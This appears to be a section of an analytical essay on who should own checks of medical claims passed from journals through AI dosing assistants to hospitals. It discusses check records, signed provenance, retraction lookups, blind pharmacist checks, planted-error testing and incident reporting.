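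To catch bixonimania, the company could compare each disease named in an answer with a standard list, such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some real diseases would be missing, as Covid-19 was at first, so a person would have to check the unmatched names. Anyone who opened the first preprint would have found the admission that it was made up. Preprints.org could have found it too, but only by reading every submission that closely, while the company needs to read only the papers behind its answers. The patients who asked chatbots about their eyelids had no doctor at the end of the chain, so the end-to-end argument gives little reason to leave this check until last.

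No journal or vendor can complete the check on the child's dose, because none of them knows how well the child's kidneys work. The prescriber has to own the decision, though the hospital can make the check easier by having its software show the latest kidney test beside the dose.

The mistyped dose needs both kinds of check. It is three times too high for any 20 kg child, and the vendor could catch this without knowing anything about the patient. A doctor adjusting for weak kidneys might halve the dose from 600 mg a day to 300 mg, which is still more than the 200 mg a healthy child of that weight should get.

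### One owner or several

If one party owns a check and everyone knows it, the parties can't all assume that someone else did it. But the owner becomes a single point of failure. This is worse when the owner is a vendor, because its mistake reaches every hospital that uses the product, while a doctor who misses a wrong dose harms her own patients.

Sharing the duty keeps several barriers in place but invites each party to rely on the rest. Suppose that anyone who does check misses 10% of wrong doses. A single owner who always checks lets 10% through. Now let three parties share the job, each skipping a share s of their checks. If they skip and miss independently, the share that gets through is:

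- (s + 0.1 × (1 − s))³ = (0.1 + 0.9s)³

| Checks that each party skips | Wrong doses that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 26.2% |

Three parties sharing the checking do far better than a single owner who always checks if they rarely skip, but worse if each skips more than about 40% of the time. In the volunteer's dilemma with three layers, each layer skips 45% of the time when the burden of a check is a fifth of its benefit. Real checkers also tend to miss the same claims, which weakens the case for sharing, though a real owner would sometimes skip checks too.

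AI agents may not respond to shared duties as people do. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain in which each agent could report faults. Some agents were told that reporting was their own duty and that they couldn't pass it on, while others were told that everyone shared it. Arslan had predicted that sharing the duty would do more damage as the number of companies rose from one to six, but found no such effect.

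A separate AI auditor then tried to identify the step where each fault began. With one of the two models tested, in cases where none of the agents had named the right step, an auditor that read their reports found it 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An auditor that read the original documents instead found it in 60.3% of the same cases. A single owner is therefore of little use if it works from others' conclusions.

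Some legal writers object to single ownership on principle. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties contribute to an outcome, it is incoherent to hold one of them responsible for all of it, and that responsibility should depend on what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A new Colorado law takes this approach by dividing fault between developers and deployers in discrimination claims over automated decisions (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

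This is a good rule for dividing compensation, but a poor one for deciding who checks the drug label. After a child is injured, a court can weigh the evidence for months and then divide the damages between four parties. Before the injury, making everyone responsible "according to their contribution" gives none of them a definite task. The law could assign the comparison with the label to the vendor and the adjustment for the child to the doctor, and still make the journal pay part of the damages if its referees were careless.

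The hospital pharmacist can then be a backup for both checks. She has her own reference books and can see the child's records, so she may catch errors that the vendor and the doctor miss. But if the vendor starts to skip comparisons because a pharmacist will review the order anyway, the hospital is back to one check, and the pharmacist won't know that she is the only one checking.

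## How to assign a check and prove it was made

If every dose reached the pharmacist with a record of who had already compared it with what, she could find out whether she is the only one checking. To arrange this, a hospital would have to name one owner for each check and require that owner to record it. It would also have to test the checks now and then, because people can fill in a record without doing the check.

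### One hospital's dosing assistant

Suppose the hospital sets up its search box as an assistant that answers dosing questions. Each day doctors ask it 200 questions about adults' doses and 20 about children's. The vendor's index contains 1,000 passages that recommend a dose. The hospital, the vendor and the journals could divide the work as follows. The times are assumptions, meant only to show which checks take the most work.

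| Layer | Check | Owner | Record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Compare the paper's dose with the trial protocol | One named referee | Statement published with the paper | 30 minutes per paper |
| Vendor, when adding a paper | Compare the dose with the drug's label | The vendor's pharmacist | Check record stored with the passage | 15 minutes per passage, or 250 hours for the index |
| Vendor, when answering | Look for a retraction or correction | A named engineer | Time and result of the lookup | About a second per answer |
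| Hospital | Plant known errors and count the misses | Clinical safety officer | Miss rate for each check | 75 hours per 300 errors |
| Hospital pharmacist | Work out the dose without seeing the assistant's | Pharmacist on duty | Her dose, entered before she sees the other | 5 minutes each, or 2.5 hours a day for 30 answers |
| Doctor | Decide whether the dose suits this patient | Prescriber | Note in the patient's record | 1 minute per prescription |

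If 100 hospitals use the index, the vendor's 250 hours come to two and a half hours per hospital. The pharmacist's work takes more time in the end because every hospital has to repeat it every day.

Vendors and researchers have tried some of these checks separately, but nobody seems to have published results from a hospital that combined them. The closest thing to hospital guidance is *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York. It calls for biomedical AI tools to flag retracted papers automatically, consult several retraction sources, show the date of their information and let users report errors. These recommendations are for research tools, and it reports no results from a dosing assistant.

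### What goes into a check record

A check record is a short statement passed on with a claim. For the mistyped antibiotic dose, the vendor's pharmacist might write this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Children: 10 mg per kilogram, three times a day |
| Source and version | The journal paper, as first published |
| What was tested | Dose compared with the children's dose on the drug's label |
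| By whom | The pharmacist's name |
| When | 14 September 2026 |
| Result | Failed: the label gives 10 mg per kilogram per day, in three doses |
| Expiry | 14 March 2027, or sooner if the paper or label changes |

The third field matters most because a record marked only "verified" could mean that somebody just clicked the link. This record shows that the pharmacist used the label and did not open the trial protocol. Since the dose failed the check, the assistant should withhold it and show the label's dose instead.

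The vendor can't rely on the language model to pass the record on, because the model might leave it out when shortening an answer. Ordinary software should display the record beside the answer. The software also has to detect any change the model makes to the dose, which it can do if the record stores the amount, unit and frequency as separate values. If any of these differs from the value in the finished answer, the record no longer applies.

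When a record is missing or has expired, the next layer should treat the claim as unchecked, however good the journal. The assistant could then link to the label without giving a dose, and put the question in the pharmacist's queue. People will be tempted to relax this rule because on the first day none of the 1,000 passages has a record, so the assistant would refuse every question. The vendor could start by checking the passages on children's doses and on drugs for which a small error is dangerous, and leave other dosing questions switched off until it has checked the passages for those too.

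People can also fill in a record without checking carefully. In their review of nurses' double-checking, Zhao and colleagues warn that a documented check was not necessarily independent or attentive, and that studies often counted the documentation anyway. The form can make this harder by requiring the checker to enter what she found. If it hides the paper's dose until the vendor's pharmacist has typed in the dose on the label, she has to open the label or make up a number.

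### Signed records prove origin

Software companies already pass signed records along their supply chains. A company that installs a program depends on code from many strangers, any of whom could have altered it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto, a framework in which the people or machines responsible for each step sign a statement about it. Each statement identifies its subject, such as a file, and gives the type of claim and the claim itself. SLSA, a set of supply-chain standards, uses this format for build records. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a build record covers who or what built the program, the instructions and settings used, and the exact components. Sigstore links signatures to accounts people already have and enters the signatures in a public log.

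A hospital and its vendor could use most of this. The dose would be the subject of the record, and the vendor's pharmacist would sign the record with her work account. A public log would make it hard for the vendor to backdate a record after an accident.

The C2PA standard attaches a signed history of origin and edits to images, video and other content. *Sentry* (2025) describes Atlas, a system that uses C2PA to trace how developers made a machine-learning model.

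None of this shows that a claim is true. A signature on the antibiotic paper would prove that real researchers wrote it and that nobody had changed it since, but the paper would still contain the typing error. Osmanovic Thunström could also have signed the bixonimania preprints. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating a signed build record as proof that a program meets its requirements or is safe. The record of a file's origin can also be incomplete. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

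A signed check record is better evidence because it covers a comparison with the label, but the signer can still lie. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), which reports on keeping programming records on a blockchain, acknowledges that someone could fabricate the content before the system records it. The vendor's pharmacist could likewise sign 1,000 records in an afternoon without opening a label. The hospital might notice this from the timestamps, since honest work would have taken weeks, and it can repeat a few comparisons itself.

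### Looking up the paper when the assistant answers

A journal may retract or correct a paper the day after the vendor's pharmacist signs her record, so the assistant has to look up each source again whenever it answers. Staff update the Retraction Watch database every working day, according to Crossref's guide, *Retraction Watch*. Crossref also lets software look up a single paper by its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give it. The software should check the database instead of relying on the model. Thelwall found that offline models rarely described a sound paper as retracted, but when they did, they often made up a detailed retraction notice.

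The best evidence that a lookup helps comes from MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). In June 2025, its journalists asked the research tool Consensus questions based on 21 retracted papers, and it cited 18 of them without a warning. The company then began using retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In an August test of the same papers, Consensus cited five. This is a single before-and-after comparison, but the drop is too large to be chance.

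One source of retraction data is not enough, because databases differ on which papers were retracted. *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) reports that 49,924 papers were listed as retracted in at least one of four databases in April 2023, and that the databases conflicted on more than a fifth of them. But adding sources can also add false alarms. The research catalogue OpenAlex had marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern, according to its notice to users, *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, 2024).

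The antibiotic paper's error is a typing mistake, so the journal would probably correct the table rather than retract the paper. The lookup might miss that correction, because the Retraction Watch database covers corrections less thoroughly than retractions. If it did find the correction, software that treats every notice as a retraction would reject a paper whose dose was now right. The assistant should instead withhold the old passage until the vendor has indexed the corrected version and its pharmacist has written a new record.

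The result of the check then has to reach the doctor. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay tested research tools with retracted papers. Two of them, scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant, summarised a paper without a warning even though their search records correctly labelled it as retracted. Tay recommends leaving retracted papers out by default and using ordinary software to mark any that a user needs. He also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed in large letters across the page, and ChatGPT and Gemini summarised it without mentioning the retraction. They were 2025 models and he tried very few papers, but a hospital that allows uploads should have its software find the DOI in each file and look it up.

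Even a perfect lookup finds only the retractions that publishers have announced. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found that the median delay between publication and retraction ranged from weeks to years, depending on the publisher. Elsevier had retracted about 4 papers in every 10,000 and Hindawi 320. Some of that difference must reflect how willing publishers are to act, so a clean result means less from a publisher that seldom retracts. The record should therefore read "no notice found on 5 December" and never "valid". Clarivate likewise considers one check insufficient, so its reference manager, EndNote, shows a warning when a writer inserts a retracted paper into a document.

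### A second dose worked out blind

For the 20 questions about children, the hospital pharmacist works out each dose herself. The software shows her the child's age, weight, kidney tests and other drugs, but hides the assistant's answer until she has used her own reference book and entered a dose. For the 20 kg child, she would enter 67 mg three times a day and then see the assistant's 200 mg beside it. The doctor and pharmacist must settle the difference before the doctor can prescribe.

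She also checks a random 10 of the 200 adults' answers. A 5% sample does little to protect individual patients. If the assistant gives the same wrong dose to n doctors, the chance that she has checked at least one of those answers is 1 − 0.95^n. That chance passes 50% at the 14th doctor and 90% at the 45th. The sample is more useful for estimating how often the assistant is wrong.

Each pharmacist should regularly receive her own results, because in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* people who shared a job made less effort only when they expected no individual feedback. The evidence from wards is more limited. Zhao and colleagues found reports that feedback, visual reminders and barcode audits led nurses to do more of the required double-checks. However, only four of their 14 studies tested any remedy, and more checks do not necessarily catch more errors.

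When the hospital is short of staff, it will weaken the blind check first. Somebody will suggest showing the pharmacist the assistant's dose to save time, which would turn her check into a primed one. At night there may be no pharmacist. The assistant should then state that nobody has made the second check, so the doctor knows to open the label herself.

### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

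A hospital can plant known errors and count how many get through to work out how many its checks miss. It can't work this out by counting only the errors that come to light.

Suppose a check misses a share p of such errors. The chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)^n. A hospital that sees a perfect score can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
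- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A vendor that claims a miss rate below 1% therefore needs to catch all of about 300 planted errors. If it misses one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the vendor needs about 475 planted errors.

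Retracted papers are convenient to use as planted errors because nobody has to invent them. Labenbacher and colleagues used 15 retracted papers, so even a tool that got all of them right might still fail on 18% of retracted papers.

People are harder to test on enough cases. If ten pharmacists share 300 planted errors and catch them all, the hospital can say that the group misses fewer than 1%. But each pharmacist has seen only 30, so her own miss rate could still be 10%. Each case takes ten minutes to write and five to check, so the round takes 75 hours of work. At one case a day, it takes ten months, and by then some of the staff will have left. Software takes much less time to test, so the hospital can require the vendor to run 300 retracted papers through the lookup after every update.

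The safety officer also has to mix in correct doses, because otherwise a checker could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. When Thelwall asked three language models whether published papers contained clear errors of method, one of them, Gemma 3, answered yes for more than 95% of the papers from each of eight journals. It would have caught almost any planted error, but its answers would have been useless for telling flawed papers from sound ones.

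The 3/n rule holds only for errors like the planted ones. If the safety officer alters doses only in the assistant's answers, software that compares each answer with its paper will catch all 300 and still pass the mistyped table, so she needs to alter some of the papers too.

That creates false medical documents, and the bixonimania team showed how far those can spread. A hospital has no reason to put them online, and it can take further precautions:

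1. Use invented patients, whose records cannot lead to a real prescription.
2. Keep altered papers in a separate copy of the index, cut off from the live assistant, the web and anything the vendor uses for training.
3. List every planted error, with an end date, in a register that the checkers cannot see.
4. Reveal each error to the checker as soon as she has answered.
5. After the end date, search the live system for every error on the register and delete any copies.

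Pharmacists may learn to recognise invented patients and take extra care with them, which would make the miss rate look lower than it is. Cases adapted from old records, with the names and other details changed, would be harder to spot.

### Reports that reach the earlier layers

Some errors will get past every check. Reporting an error can stop it from harming another patient, but only if the report reaches someone who can fix the source.

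*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and consulted ChatGPT. He replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, and was later admitted to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment. They could not retrieve the conversation, and concluded that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him.

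Doctors record their advice in patients' notes, and harmful drugs lead to adverse-event reports. DeVerna and colleagues argue that harm from a chatbot usually leaves no record outside the company that runs it, so clinicians can't correct the advice and regulators can't see a pattern. They want users to have a right to access their own health conversations, and want companies to let others report, combine and investigate harmful answers as health services do with drug reactions. They give no figures on how often such harm occurs, and they acknowledge that wider access to health conversations creates a privacy risk. But the bromide case alone is a good argument for letting patients retrieve what they were told.

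The hospital is better placed than the man's doctors were, because it can keep each question and answer with the passages and check records behind it. If a nurse notices that a child is about to get 200 mg three times a day, her report can include the answer's reference number. The vendor can then find the passage, withdraw it, and warn every hospital where the assistant has used it. The vendor should also write to the journal, because only the journal can correct the paper. The hospital also has to search for places where the wrong dose was copied, such as the ward's handbook.

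Software would not raise all of these alarms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors found the rest. It also notes that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered among the companies involved.

The nurse's report describes a near miss, which the law may not require anyone to pass on. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives a company 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm to health, but it defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. A hospital that waited for such harm would lose its best chance to fix the paper, so its contract with the vendor should also cover near misses.

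Counting reports is a poor way to tell whether the assistant is getting safer, because a ward with a conscientious nurse will send more of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) frames its questions around a population and a period, such as how many conversations about self-harm went badly in a year. The hospital could ask how many children's doses in a month differed from the label. Public databases can't make up for the weakness of report counts. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used a public database to infer which phase self-driving car incidents had reached, and the results agreed with California's mandatory reports barely more often than they would by chance.

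An earlier layer can also ignore a report, though courts may sometimes force it to act. In May 2026, a Munich court barred Google from repeating falsehoods about certain publishers in its AI search summaries. As DeVerna and colleagues recount, the court did not accept that Google could escape responsibility by telling people to check the results. The ruling is preliminary and concerned reputations, not health. A hospital can act faster by setting a deadline for replies in the vendor's contract and keeping the power to block a paper in its own system the same day.
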